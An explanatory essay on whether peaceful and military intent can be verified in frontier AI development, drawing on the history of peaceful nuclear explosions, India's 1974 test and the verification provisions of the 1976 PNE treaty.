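# Can Civilian and Military Intent Be Told Apart in Frontier AI Development?

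## What does it mean to verify a peaceful purpose?

Verifying a peaceful purpose means establishing, from evidence other than an actor's own word, that the actor intends a technology for civilian or beneficial ends. Governments faced this problem from the late 1950s, when some states proposed using nuclear explosions for excavation or gas extraction and their rivals had to decide whether these blasts were really weapons tests. The sponsors called them peaceful nuclear explosions (PNEs), and India described its 1974 explosion the same way. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibited every nuclear explosion, whatever its stated purpose.

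A similar question now arises over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that is good at repairing software is usually good at finding ways to break it, and knowledge that helps develop a vaccine may also help make a pathogen more dangerous. The companies and governments that develop or use such models mostly describe their aims as defensive, medical or commercial. Some may be lying, and others may change their minds.

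### Terms

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) distinguishes two meanings of "dual-use". American federal regulations use the term for items with both commercial and military (or weapons-proliferation) applications, while other writers use it for any technology that can do both good and harm. The meanings overlap, but some harm is not military, such as when a criminal locks a hospital's computers for ransom, and some military technology, such as air-defence software, arguably does good. Disputes between states are mostly about whether a technology is civilian or military, while disputes over cyber tools and biology are more often about whether it is beneficial or harmful.

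Capability, use, stated purpose and intent also need to be distinguished. A capability is what a model or facility can do, and a use is what somebody does with it. The stated purpose is what an actor says a capability or activity is for, while intent is what the actor actually plans to do. Testers can measure a capability, and a use often leaves traces. Outsiders can't observe intent directly, so they have to infer it, and even a correct inference can soon be out of date if the actor's plans change.

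OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A vulnerability is a flaw that an outsider can exploit to make a program do something its owner does not want. A programmer who sends the request may want a list of flaws to repair. An intruder who has obtained the same code wants the same list to choose a way in. The request, the capability and the answer are identical in both cases. Only the next step differs, and it may happen on a computer that the model's developer never sees.

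### Who checks whom

People make claims of peaceful purpose at three levels, and the checker's powers differ a great deal between them.

A developer checking a user's claim of peaceful purpose runs the model itself, so it can refuse requests, monitor traffic and ask for identification. OpenAI trains its models to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and runs automated classifiers that look for suspicious cyber activity. It also offers trusted access, giving riskier capabilities only to users whose identity and work it has vetted. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* described the programme's expansion to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, with automated identity checks for individuals. OpenAI has an even more specialised model for authorised penetration testing, in which specialists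 attack a system with its owner's permission. These powers are considerable, but an identity check establishes who a user is, and it bears on purpose only to the extent that people who have given their names misbehave less.

**A developer's claim to its government.** A government has legal authority over companies on its territory. In principle it can demand records, require licences and punish false statements, though its power to do so in practice depends on the country's law. Vague wording is a frequent obstacle to verification. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) defines a verifiable claim as one precise enough to be falsifiable, and observes that claims about AI development are often too vague to assess from public information. "We build AI for everyone's benefit" is too vague in this way. If a company said "We trained no model for a military customer this year", an auditor with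 its contracts and computing records might be able to show that the claim was false. But this claim covers much less, since the company could keep to it and still sell the finished model to an army later.

When one state tells another that its AI work is peaceful, no authority stands above both to check the claim. The second state can inspect the first's facilities only as far as the first consents, and beyond that it depends on its intelligence services. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported that the American and Chinese presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). About a week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how this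 would work. The promise concerns what officers do inside each country's closed command system. An earlier summit had produced plans for a channel on AI-related incidents, which Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, describes as a means of communication and discussion. Such a channel would be useful, but it would not give either state the right to inspect the other's systems.

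Researchers who design ways for states to check on each other have mostly turned from intent to things an inspector could count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), for instance, divides the task into confirming that large-scale computing power went to the declared uses and confirming that there were no undeclared ones. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) likewise ask how to turn the goals of AI governance into concrete, checkable claims. They report that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and still need research and testing.

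Verifying a peaceful purpose at one level does not verify it at the next. A company may fully satisfy its own government while a foreign government learns nothing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military writers who treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company's AI laboratory, as an extension of American state power. A company's honest account of its commercial purpose does little to reassure a rival that reasons this way.

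### Why evidence can fail to reveal intent

Inspection seems the natural remedy for doubtful claims. Whether it helps depends on a piece of arithmetic called Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief. Its odds form is the convenient one here:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare two probabilities. If an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a programme is military and an 80% chance that it is civilian, the prior odds that it is military are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) defines the likelihood ratio as the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The posterior odds are the odds the observer should assign after seeing the evidence.

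Jack Zlotnick, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency, took part in trials of Bayes' theorem on questions such as whether an attack was imminent. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, he calls the likelihood ratio a measure of how "diagnostic" the evidence is. If troop movements are twice as likely before a war as otherwise, the ratio is 2, and seeing them doubles the estimated odds of war. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds, no matter how much of it there is or how accurately inspectors recorded it.

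Suppose inspectors visit a data centre whose owner says it trains a civilian AI model. The figures below are invented for illustration. In each row, the inspectors start again from a 20% probability that the programme is military.

| What the inspectors find | Probability if military | Probability if civilian | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary training run on text and code | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 19% |
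| A plan for attacking a foreign power grid | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 | 88% |
| No such plan, after a search for one | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 15% |

Seeing an ordinary training run would lower an observer's suspicion of military intent by about one percentage point, say from 80% to 79%, because a military programme would train its model in nearly the same way. Two governments that disagreed before the visit would therefore still disagree after it. Finding an attack plan would be decisive, but not finding one is much weaker evidence, because a competent military programme would probably keep such a plan somewhere else.

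Repeating the same inspection may not help. If a military programme passes the first inspection because its training run looks ordinary, it will pass the tenth for the same reason, so the ten results are not independent. A different sort of access might help, for example to contracts, staff or records of who uses the finished model. The likelihood ratio describes a particular piece of evidence, not the technology as a whole, so a ratio near 1 for one kind of inspection does not prove that all inspection is futile. How often better access would produce a ratio far from 1 is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between fields.

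Zlotnick's examples from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 add two complications. First, evidence of intent can go out of date. Soviet leaders gave public assurances that summer that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Zlotnick argues that even an analyst who trusted the speakers should have given these assurances less weight as time passed, because governments reconsider their decisions. Second, prior belief affects which evidence an analyst accepts. Refugees reported seeing objects that looked like medium-range missiles, but an analyst who thought Moscow would never do anything so foolish had a reason to doubt them. The prior then enters the calculation twice, once as the starting estimate and again when the analyst discounts evidence that might have corrected it.

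### When a statement of purpose counts as evidence

A declaration of peaceful intent has a likelihood ratio close to 1 on its own, because a dishonest actor would make it as readily as an honest one. To be informative, it must come with something a dishonest actor would find harder to provide, which scholars of international relations call a costly signal. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, specifies that the signal must be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender but need not be costly to an honest one.

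With the same invented figures, the suspicion stays at 20% if every programme declares a peaceful purpose. If the declaration comes with a condition that half of the military programmes would refuse and every civilian programme would accept, accepting it lowers the suspicion to 11%. If a fifth of the civilian programmes would also refuse, perhaps because the condition exposes trade secrets, accepting it lowers the suspicion only to 14%.

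A 2023 brief from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applies four kinds of costly signal to AI:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models before release. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, contrasted this with sinking costs.
- Sunk costs fall at the outset, as when a state pays for large testing facilities.
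- Instalment costs continue into the future. Accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres is an example.
- Reducible costs also fall at the outset, but the sender can recover them over time, depending on what it does. CSET's examples include investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

Some of these separate honest actors from liars better than others. A testing facility costs a government with aggressive plans about as much as it costs a peaceful one, and the aggressive government may have uses for it too. Patell and Guest, who ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, think that signals which only convey information are unlikely to work well. The prize might be so large that an aggressive state would accept the sacrifice a signal requires, wait, and break its word once it had the advantage. They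 add that a state's intentions may change as dominance comes within reach, so a signal that is sincere today may be poor evidence of the intentions of the government that eventually holds the technology.

Yoder also finds that many of the most prominent ways to reassure a rival make the sender more vulnerable, so peaceful states hesitate to use them and end up looking like hostile ones. Companies face a milder version of this problem. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) concludes that a signal that is easy to fake can still work if it carries a cost, provided that the cost does not weigh too heavily on honest senders. That conclusion rests on a mathematical model that assumes the same parties deal with one another repeatedly.

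None of this makes reassurance impossible, as Yoder states explicitly. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may need far less than certainty. If it already doubts that the United States could gain such an advantage or would exploit it, a modest increase in confidence might be enough to keep it from attacking first. But this is a lower standard for verification than knowing what the other side intends.

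### Judging purpose, measuring a proxy, banning the category

Governments that could not observe intent have responded in three ways. One is to keep purpose as the legal standard and try to judge it. Such a rule, called a purpose test, allows or forbids an activity according to what it is for. Of the three responses, it preserves the most civilian benefit but requires the strongest evidence, because someone has to find facts that distinguish a peaceful programme from a military one.

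Another response is to regulate a measurable proxy for intent, such as the yield of an explosion, the quantity of a material or the place where work happens. In AI, the usual proposed proxy is computing power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, with checks that depend on tracking specialised chips. Inspectors would then check whether a training run exceeded the limit, which can be far easier to determine from the evidence than the run's purpose. However, such a limit would allow a small military model while prohibiting a large medical one.

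A category ban forbids an activity whatever its stated purpose, as the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does with nuclear explosions. Inspectors still have to detect the activity, but they don't have to determine its purpose, and claiming a peaceful one is no defence. The ban also rules out benign uses. It requires a category with clear boundaries, and "dangerous AI capability" may be harder to delimit than "nuclear explosion".

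### What nuclear history can establish about AI

The comparison between nuclear technology and AI is popular but disputed. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from one for the other. The works report large differences. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, while AI is general-purpose software that changes quickly and has applications across the economy, and private companies lead its development. There is also no agreement about AI's dangers like the one about nuclear weapons that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Another difference, which Hickey (2024) stresses in *The GPT Dilemma*, is that AI models' broad abilities make it easy to turn a civilian model to military use, so it is hard to discern why another state is developing one.

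Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology remains useful because much of the comparison's value does not depend on the two being closely similar. Nuclear history provides concepts, examples of arrangements that failed, and evidence that governments once took very ambitious proposals seriously. It cannot show how often such arrangements succeed, because there was only one nuclear age, nobody can rerun it under different rules, and the surviving record may be biased.

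The record of peaceful nuclear explosions can show how claims of peaceful purpose were handled when the evidence was ambiguous, and what negotiators tried instead. It cannot show that the same remedy would work for AI, or that verification of AI must fail. Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of nuclear arms control, one of the works in Hatz's review, concluded that verifying AI agreements might become about as manageable as nuclear verification has been, if states concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in advance.

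## Were peaceful nuclear explosions ever distinguishable from weapons tests?

Peaceful nuclear explosions (PNEs) were attractive because they offered cheap energy for moving or breaking rock. A device buried at a shallow depth leaves a crater that could serve as a reservoir, and a row of craters could form a stretch of canal. A device buried deep can crack the surrounding rock or hollow out a cavity while keeping nearly all its radioactivity underground. Interest grew in the 1950s after the development of thermonuclear devices, which use a small fission bomb to set off fusion. Their designers hoped to cut the cost and radioactivity of an explosion of a given size about tenfold.

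### What the two programmes did

The US Atomic Energy Commission set up Project Plowshare in the summer of 1957. *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 2000) is a technical history of Plowshare and its Soviet counterpart. Nordyke worked at Lawrence Livermore, one of the American weapons laboratories.

Plowshare's best-known explosion, Sedan, took place at the Nevada Test Site on 6 July 1962. Engineers buried a 104-kiloton device 194 metres down in dry desert soil, and it left a crater roughly 400 metres across and 100 metres deep. They wanted to know how crater size varies with the size of the explosion. Most of the later excavation work served a plan for a new sea-level canal across Central America. Radioactive fallout was the main hazard, so the Atomic Energy Commission used nine more tests to develop an explosive that drew very little of its energy from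 fission. The canal study ended in 1970, and the excavation work stopped soon after.

Three other experiments, Gasbuggy (1967), Rulison (1969) and Rio Blanco (1973), used nuclear explosions to try to free natural gas from rock too dense for ordinary wells. All three produced significantly more gas than nearby conventional wells, but the gas contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Nordyke reports that the projected dose to the public was below 1% of natural background radiation. But American consumers were unlikely to accept any radioactivity in their gas, and the method would have needed hundreds of wells to be profitable. When Plowshare ended in 1977, after 12 field experiments, none of its applications was in industrial use.

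The Soviet Union at first denounced peaceful nuclear explosions. In September 1958 Vasiliy Emelyanov, its chief delegate at a Geneva conference on atomic energy, called them a "cover" for evading a halt to bomb tests. By 1965 his government had its own programme, which eventually carried out about ten times as many field explosions as Plowshare. Geologists used the shock waves from 39 of them to map the deep structure of the Earth's crust. Another 25 created underground storage cavities for the gas industry, and 21 were meant to increase the flow of oil or gas.

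Five explosions were meant to seal gas wells that had burned or blown out of control. A well at Urtabulak, in Uzbekistan, had been blowing since 1963. In 1966 engineers exploded a 30-kiloton device underground beside it, and the shifting rock squeezed the well shut. This is probably the clearest example of a nuclear explosion that solved a civilian problem.

### How many Soviet explosions there were

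Published totals for the Soviet programme range from 122 to 239. Nordyke lists 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988, involving about 128 devices, and gives the date, location and sponsoring ministry of each. The official Russian list has 124 explosions and 135 devices, according to Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program*. Seven of the 124 were at Semipalatinsk, a weapons test site in Kazakhstan. Compilers differ over whether to count engineering explosions there, which may explain the small difference between the two lists.

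The figure of 239 matches neither list and is probably a double count. Some accounts describe two Soviet programmes, one with 124 explosions and the other with 115, which add up to 239. In Nordyke's history, 115 is the number of sites where the 122 explosions he lists took place. Adding the 40 tests that Soviet designers carried out to develop devices and techniques for civilian work would bring his total only to 162. The best figure is therefore 122, or 124 by the official count.

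The treaties that the two countries negotiated in the 1970s defined a PNE by its location rather than its purpose. Lamont-Doherty explains that the term covered any nuclear explosion away from a declared weapons test site. The Semipalatinsk explosions would therefore not qualify, even if their only aim was to dig a reservoir.

### What an outside observer could tell

Many of the Soviet explosions looked civilian because of where and how they took place. A string of small explosions along a line hundreds of kilometres long makes sense as a geological survey and would be an awkward way to test warheads. A single explosion beside a burning gas well is also fairly easy to interpret as an attempt to put out the fire. In these cases, an observer with good information could have been confident about the explosions' immediate use.

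Other cases misled foreign governments or remain unresolved. In January 1965 Soviet engineers exploded a 140-kiloton device in the dry bed of the Chagan river, on the edge of the Semipalatinsk test site, to create a reservoir. About a fifth of the radioactive products escaped, and American and Japanese monitors detected some of them over Japan. The United States took the explosion for a large weapons test that had leaked by accident, and complained. It was apparently wrong, though the guess was reasonable given the explosion's size and location. The reservoir was still supplying water to cattle when Nordyke wrote.

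Nordyke's tables list a series of large explosions in salt at Azgir, north of the Caspian Sea, under a civilian purpose, the production of heavy elements. In four of them, engineers fired two or three devices at once in the same hole, and the yields varied widely. Nordyke suggests that these may have been weapons tests diverted from Semipalatinsk, or weapons tests that also made cavities for industry. He could not settle the matter, even though the Russian government had by then published the general purpose of every Soviet nuclear explosion.

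The purpose of three explosions on the Mangyshlak Plateau, between the Caspian and Aral seas, is similarly in doubt. Their stated purpose was to study craters that might store water, but no reports describe any attempt to use them for this. Nordyke (1998), in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*, an earlier version of the same history, mentions unconfirmed newspaper reports that the military was really looking for a place to test much larger weapons. He finds this consistent with the timing. Both superpowers were then developing megaton-range warheads, and the Soviet military opened a new site for large tests soon afterwards.

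Explosions with a genuine civilian purpose could also have a military benefit. A senior weapons designer headed the Soviet programme, and the two main Soviet weapons laboratories supplied its explosives. Five of the 40 tests to develop devices for civilian use took place simultaneously with weapons tests. The American programme, Plowshare, also added experiments to weapons tests.

Peaceful nuclear explosions were very hard to separate from weapons work, Nordyke explains, because learning to design better civilian devices also meant learning to design better weapons. Digging a canal, for instance, required explosives that relied more on fusion and less on fission. A civilian device might differ from a warhead in size, weight and radioactivity, so an expert who could open it might learn something about its intended use. But even if measuring instruments were forbidden at the site, the size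 of the explosion or a few microscopic particles of debris could show the designers whether a new idea had worked. Only the designers knew the design well enough to interpret the result, so foreign observers might watch an entire canal being dug without knowing what the weapons laboratory had learned.

### The argument at Geneva in 1966

This overlap became a practical issue when governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons would promise not to acquire them. Adrian Fisher set out the American position in a 1966 speech to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the Geneva body negotiating the treaty. He argued that a state without nuclear weapons would inevitably acquire a weapons capability if it developed nuclear explosives for any purpose, so the treaty should treat peaceful explosives and weapons alike.

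Fisher supported this with an economic argument. The most promising projects, which involved moving earth, needed sophisticated thermonuclear devices because fission devices released too much radioactivity and used material that was too expensive. After years of study, even the United States had not yet demonstrated an application that was both technically sound and economic. A state starting from nothing would face far greater difficulties and could not justify the expense. He concluded that its programme "could hardly be accepted by the world as involving peaceful purposes only".

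The first of these arguments is about capability. It does not depend on knowing what a government intends, and it has held up well. The economic argument is about intent. A government interested only in civilian benefits would not pay for such a programme, so one that does pay probably wants something else. In Bayesian terms, Fisher was claiming that a government was much more likely to develop an explosive if its purpose was military than if it was civilian.

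That inference is weaker than it looks, because governments often fund uneconomic technology for prestige, and the United States was itself funding peaceful explosions that had not yet proved worthwhile. Fisher's technical point also applied mainly to excavation. A state that wanted to break up ore deep underground might manage with an ordinary fission device, although the cost would still be hard to justify.

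V. C. Trivedi, India's delegate, accepted that peaceful nuclear explosives used the same technology as weapons, but he objected that this did not justify denying it to some states and leaving it to others. Under the American proposal, countries that already had bombs could continue to use nuclear explosions in their economies, while all other countries would give up the right to develop them. Trivedi called this "atomic apartheid". India was willing to discuss international regulation of peaceful explosions if the same rules applied to all states.

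Brazil also wanted to keep the right to develop peaceful nuclear explosives. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, permitted peaceful explosions even with devices similar to those in weapons. Brazil took this to mean it could build its own. The United States replied that the treaty also prohibited nuclear weapons, and that nobody could make a nuclear explosive device that was not in effect a weapon.

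India and the United States largely agreed about the physics. They disagreed about who should bear the burden that arose because the technology for peaceful nuclear explosions could not be separated from weapons technology, and better inspection would not have resolved that disagreement.

### The bargain in Article V

Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, responded to these complaints. Nordyke describes it as an attempt to win over reluctant states such as India, Argentina and Brazil. States without nuclear weapons would give up all nuclear explosives, including peaceful ones. In return, the nuclear-weapon states would make the benefits of peaceful explosions available to them without discrimination, through an international body or by direct agreement. The charge for the devices would be as low as possible and exclude research and development costs.

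Under the treaty, a supplier would in effect sell the explosion as a service. It could blast a harbour for another country while keeping control of the device and its design. Nobody would have to judge whether the customer's purpose was sincere, because a customer with secret military plans would learn little about how to build a bomb. Much of the civilian benefit would survive, at least in principle.

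The arrangement did not resolve India's complaint about equality, since the existing nuclear powers could still develop and explode their own devices. It was also never tested in practice. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened an office for peaceful explosions and held five technical meetings between 1970 and 1976. The United States worked with Thailand to study a canal there, and with Egypt and West Germany to study connecting Egypt's Qattara Depression to the Mediterranean, but no international project went ahead. Demand for peaceful explosions faded before any supplier had to deliver one, so the failure is little evidence of whether a service of this kind can separate benefits from dangerous knowledge.

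### India's explosion of 1974

India refused to sign the treaty, but it had made earlier promises about the reactor that would supply the plutonium for its first nuclear device. CIRUS, a research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay, began operating in 1960. Canada helped build it, and the United States supplied the heavy water, which slows neutrons so that the reactor can run on natural uranium. Work on the reactor began before international safeguards, the system of accounting and inspection for nuclear material, were in effect, so the suppliers relied mainly on India's promises.

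The American contract of March 1960 limited the heavy water to "research into and use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes" but did not say whether an explosion could be peaceful. Ten years later, the U.S. Department of State (1970) wrote in a telegram to its embassy in New Delhi that peaceful explosives were "indistinguishable" from nuclear weapons and that using plutonium from CIRUS in one would break the contract, whatever the intended purpose. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) shows that the department gave India this warning in October 1970. Pierre Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, also warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device.

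India therefore knew how its suppliers interpreted the agreements but had not accepted that interpretation. In February 1972 the State Department's intelligence bureau predicted that India would probably describe any explosive as peaceful and consistent with its promises.

In an August 1972 intelligence estimate, American analysts concluded that India could produce a nuclear device within a few days to a year of deciding to do so, but they put the chances that it had decided at "roughly even". The following month, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's Nuclear Weapons Program*, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi gave scientists at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre verbal permission to build the device and prepare a test.

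India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert, at Pokhran, on 18 May 1974. The Indian government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion experiment. Homi Sethna, chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, said its purpose was to study how the blast cratered and cracked rock. Many foreign governments and commentators were sceptical, although at technical meetings on peaceful explosions India had discussed using them to mine copper and other metals.

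A month later, the CIA's *Prospects for an Indian Nuclear Force* (1974) stated that India's claim "cannot be dismissed". The device might suit several of the mining uses India had described, although a blast that exposed ore at the surface would contaminate the area and might violate the 1963 ban on explosions that spread radioactive debris abroad. The secrecy of the preparations did not settle the question, because India might have hidden even a peaceful explosion to avoid foreign pressure or the embarrassment of a public failure.

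The analysts still thought India was more likely to build a small stock of weapons under cover of a peaceful programme than to run a purely civilian one. They also noted that even a sincere effort to develop useful peaceful explosions would produce much knowledge applicable to weapons.

After India's test, Canada stopped supplying it with reactor fuel and equipment. The Soviet Union had tried to discourage the test, but it did not criticise India afterwards and stepped in to replace the Canadian supplies, as the National Security Archive recounts. Meanwhile, the main exporters of nuclear technology, including the Soviet Union, began meeting to agree on common conditions of sale, and these meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under the group's guidelines, published in 1978, exporters were to require buyers to promise not to use what they bought for any nuclear explosive device. A buyer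 who had promised this could no longer defend an explosion by calling it peaceful.

In October 1997, Raja Ramanna, who had directed the Bhabha centre at the time of the test, told the Press Trust of India, "The Pokhran test was a bomb, I can tell you now," and said it had been "not all that peaceful". The Nuclear Weapon Archive reproduces more of the statement, in which he compared the device to a gun, which remains a gun whether its owner fires at a person or at the ground.

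### Whether India meant to build an arsenal

The claim that India's 1974 device was a weapon in all but name needs different evidence from the claim that the Indian government meant to arm itself with nuclear weapons. The conclusion that India was building an arsenal in 1974, that it lied about it, and that Ramanna eventually confessed combines the two claims.

The first claim was knowable at the time, and in substance both sides had accepted it years before the test. Fisher had made the point in 1966, and Trivedi had conceded that the technology was the same. But the claim needs qualifying, because the device proved only that India could make a nuclear explosion. A usable weapon also has to be small and rugged enough for an aircraft or missile to carry, and armed forces have to learn to handle it. India had not taken these steps. Ramanna's comparison with a gun supports the claim about the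 device, but it is not evidence of what the government planned to do next.

*The Imagined Arsenal* (Joshi 2015), a working paper based on the files of two of Gandhi's senior advisers, provides the best documentary evidence on the second claim. China, which had tested its first bomb in 1964, was the only obvious reason for India to want a nuclear force. Yet a high-level committee on defence spending concluded in May 1973 that India could rule out a Chinese nuclear attack. In June 1974, a few weeks after India's test, the military chiefs submitted a new threat assessment that was mostly about Pakistan and did not mention the explosion.

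Joshi also found a dispute between two ministries. In December 1974 the Finance Ministry argued that the explosion had a deterrent value the military had overlooked, since Pakistan would now have to consider that India might drop a small nuclear weapon on it. The Defence Ministry rejected this the following month, replying that India had neither a tactical nuclear weapon nor a system for delivering one, and that its preparations depended entirely on conventional arms.

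The Finance Ministry wanted to save money by cutting conventional forces, and the Defence Ministry wanted money for them, so neither argument can be taken simply as a description of government policy. But if two of the most important ministries could not agree on the explosion's military meaning, foreign observers had little chance of inferring a settled plan from it.

Joshi sets aside the ministries' motives and looks at whether India was developing ways to deliver a bomb. He finds no sign that it was. Up to 1976, India's missile plans did not include a ballistic missile suitable for nuclear use. The air force was moving its old Canberra bombers to lesser roles and wanted new strike aircraft for conventional attacks on targets such as runways. India bought the Anglo-French Jaguar in 1978, but when its engineers tried the aircraft as a nuclear carrier in the early 1980s, they found it had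 too little ground clearance.

This is strong evidence against a plan to field a nuclear force quickly, but much weaker evidence against a slower or more secretive plan. In 1974 the CIA had predicted a small covert stock of weapons "with little or no improvement of delivery capabilities", so its analysts would also have expected to see no new bombers or missiles. The prime minister's office controlled nuclear policy closely, and no documents recording Gandhi's own thinking about the test are available. Ministries she had not consulted could have written exactly the papers Joshi found. He acknowledges that a longer-term fear of China may still have influenced her decision.

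Other historians read the archives differently. The National Interest's *The Recent Declassification of India's Secret 'Long Telegram' Shows Why It Went Nuclear* describes officials who believed that India needed a force able to survive an attack and strike Chinese cities. It reports that the Department of Atomic Energy warned that "paper tigers do not provide security", and it treats the plutonium extraction plant at Tarapur, begun in 1968, as a sign of how the prime minister's office was thinking. This shows that some officials had thought seriously about a deterrent, but not that the government had adopted their view when it approved the test.

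A third possibility is that India wanted the option of an arsenal without having decided to build one. In 1967 L. K. Jha, then Gandhi's principal secretary, advised her not to develop nuclear weapons for the present, but not to permanently give up the right to do so. Joshi reports that Jha also recommended work on missiles. An explosion that demonstrated the capability, without a programme to deploy weapons, would be consistent with that advice. The National Security Archive dates India's basic decision to produce nuclear weapons to the 1980s and considers the American forecast of a covert programme mistaken. If that is right, India may have had no settled intent in May 1974 for foreign governments to discover.

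## Why did the test ban prohibit peaceful nuclear explosions as well?

The United States and the Soviet Union, which had carried out nearly all peaceful nuclear explosions (PNEs), tried to regulate them before governments banned them. In July 1974 the two countries signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons and to declared test sites. Either side could have evaded that limit by exploding a larger device somewhere else and calling it an excavation project. Negotiators met in Moscow that October to close this loophole, and Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev signed a companion treaty on PNEs on 28 May 1976.

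### Defining a peaceful explosion by its place

According to the commentary in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes*, American officials saw "no essential distinction" between peaceful and military explosive technology. The negotiators therefore classified explosions by location. They capped any single explosion outside the weapons test sites at 150 kilotons, the same limit as for weapons tests. A group of explosions could total up to 1,500 kilotons, but if the total exceeded 150, the other side had to be able to identify and measure each explosion. Each explosion in a group had to follow the previous one within five seconds, and a chain of straight lines, none longer than 40 kilometres, had to connect their sites. A row of charges along a canal route would fit this description.

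Under an agreed statement attached to the treaty, testing a new nuclear explosive was not a "peaceful application", even if its designers intended it only for digging canals. They had to test it at a weapons site, where it counted as a weapons test.

Setting the same cap for weapons tests and PNEs removed much of the incentive to disguise one as the other. Suppose Soviet designers wanted to test a 140-kiloton warhead. They could do so legally at Semipalatinsk, so they would gain little by disguising the test as a gas-storage project. A disguise would have been useful mainly if it allowed a larger explosion, which the cap on PNEs prohibited. The State Department's commentary similarly describes the aim as preventing PNEs from providing weapons benefits that the threshold treaty precluded.

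The PNE treaty did formally include a purpose test, since Article III forbade any explosion that did not carry out a peaceful application. The original protocol, an annex reproduced in NTI's *PNE Treaty Text* (1976), also let observers at the largest projects check that local circumstances were "consistent with the stated peaceful purposes". They could look within 10 kilometres of the explosion for the pipeline or dam that should accompany a gas or water project. These checks might have exposed a crude pretence, but not a military experiment at a real gas field.

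### Depth, notice and yield

The protocol also set a minimum depth, which depended on the planned yield, the energy the explosion would release:

minimum depth in metres = 30 × (yield in kilotons)^(1/3.4)

The minimum burial depth was proportional to the 3.4th root of the yield, which meant 30 metres for a 1-kiloton device, about 59 for 10 kilotons and about 131 for 150 kilotons. The rule prohibited explosions at or near the surface but still allowed some that would leave craters. The device that dug the Sedan crater was buried 194 metres down, although the rule would have required only about 118.

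The two governments replaced the original protocol before the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. The original gave observers the right to measure yield only when the planned total exceeded 150 kilotons. Since no single explosion could legally be that large, the right applied only to groups of explosions. If a government had declared a single explosion of 149 kilotons and set off one of 200 kilotons, the other side would have had no instruments at the site.

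| | Original protocol (1976) | Protocol in force from 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | 90 days before placing the explosives if the planned yield was 100 kilotons or less, otherwise 180 days | 180 days if the planned yield exceeded 35 kilotons, plus a yearly forecast of such explosions |
| Observers on site | By right above 150 kilotons in total; between 100 and 150, only if both sides thought it appropriate | The verifying side announced at least 150 days ahead which of the permitted checks it would use |
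| Yield measurement on site | Groups above 150 kilotons | Single explosions as well |
| Local network of seismic stations | Groups above 500 kilotons | Groups above 150 kilotons, if the verifying side was also measuring yield |

The notice had to state the explosion's purpose, place, date and planned yield, and the type of rock. Observers could then examine rock samples from the hole, which mattered because explosions of the same yield produce different signals in different rock.

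The treaty relied on hydrodynamic measurement to determine the yield itself. Close to a nuclear explosion, the pressure is so high that solid rock flows like a fluid. A shock front moves outward through the rock, and at a given distance it moves faster if the explosion is larger. Technicians would lower a cable into the same hole as the device. The shock front would crush the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface would record how much of it remained at each moment. Analysts could then calculate the yield from the front's position over time. Under the 1990 protocol, the measuring zone extended up the hole by ten metres times the cube root of the yield in kilotons, or by 25 metres if that was greater. For a 150-kiloton explosion, this comes to about 53 metres.

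Each side also wanted to keep its secrets. Visitors could not look inside the canister that held the device or see documents about its design. Under the original protocol, they had to deliver two identical sets of measuring equipment. The host chose which set they used and could keep the other for up to 30 days, which would have discouraged anyone from hiding extra sensors in the equipment. The host's staff took any photographs, using instant cameras that the visitors supplied, and each side kept a copy.

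With full cooperation, observers could use these measures to establish when and where an explosion took place, its depth, yield and surrounding rock, but not what the designers had learned from it. A proven device and an experimental one of the same yield would send much the same shock through the rock, and the differences were inside a canister that observers had promised not to examine. This made the rule against development testing away from the weapons sites almost impossible to verify.

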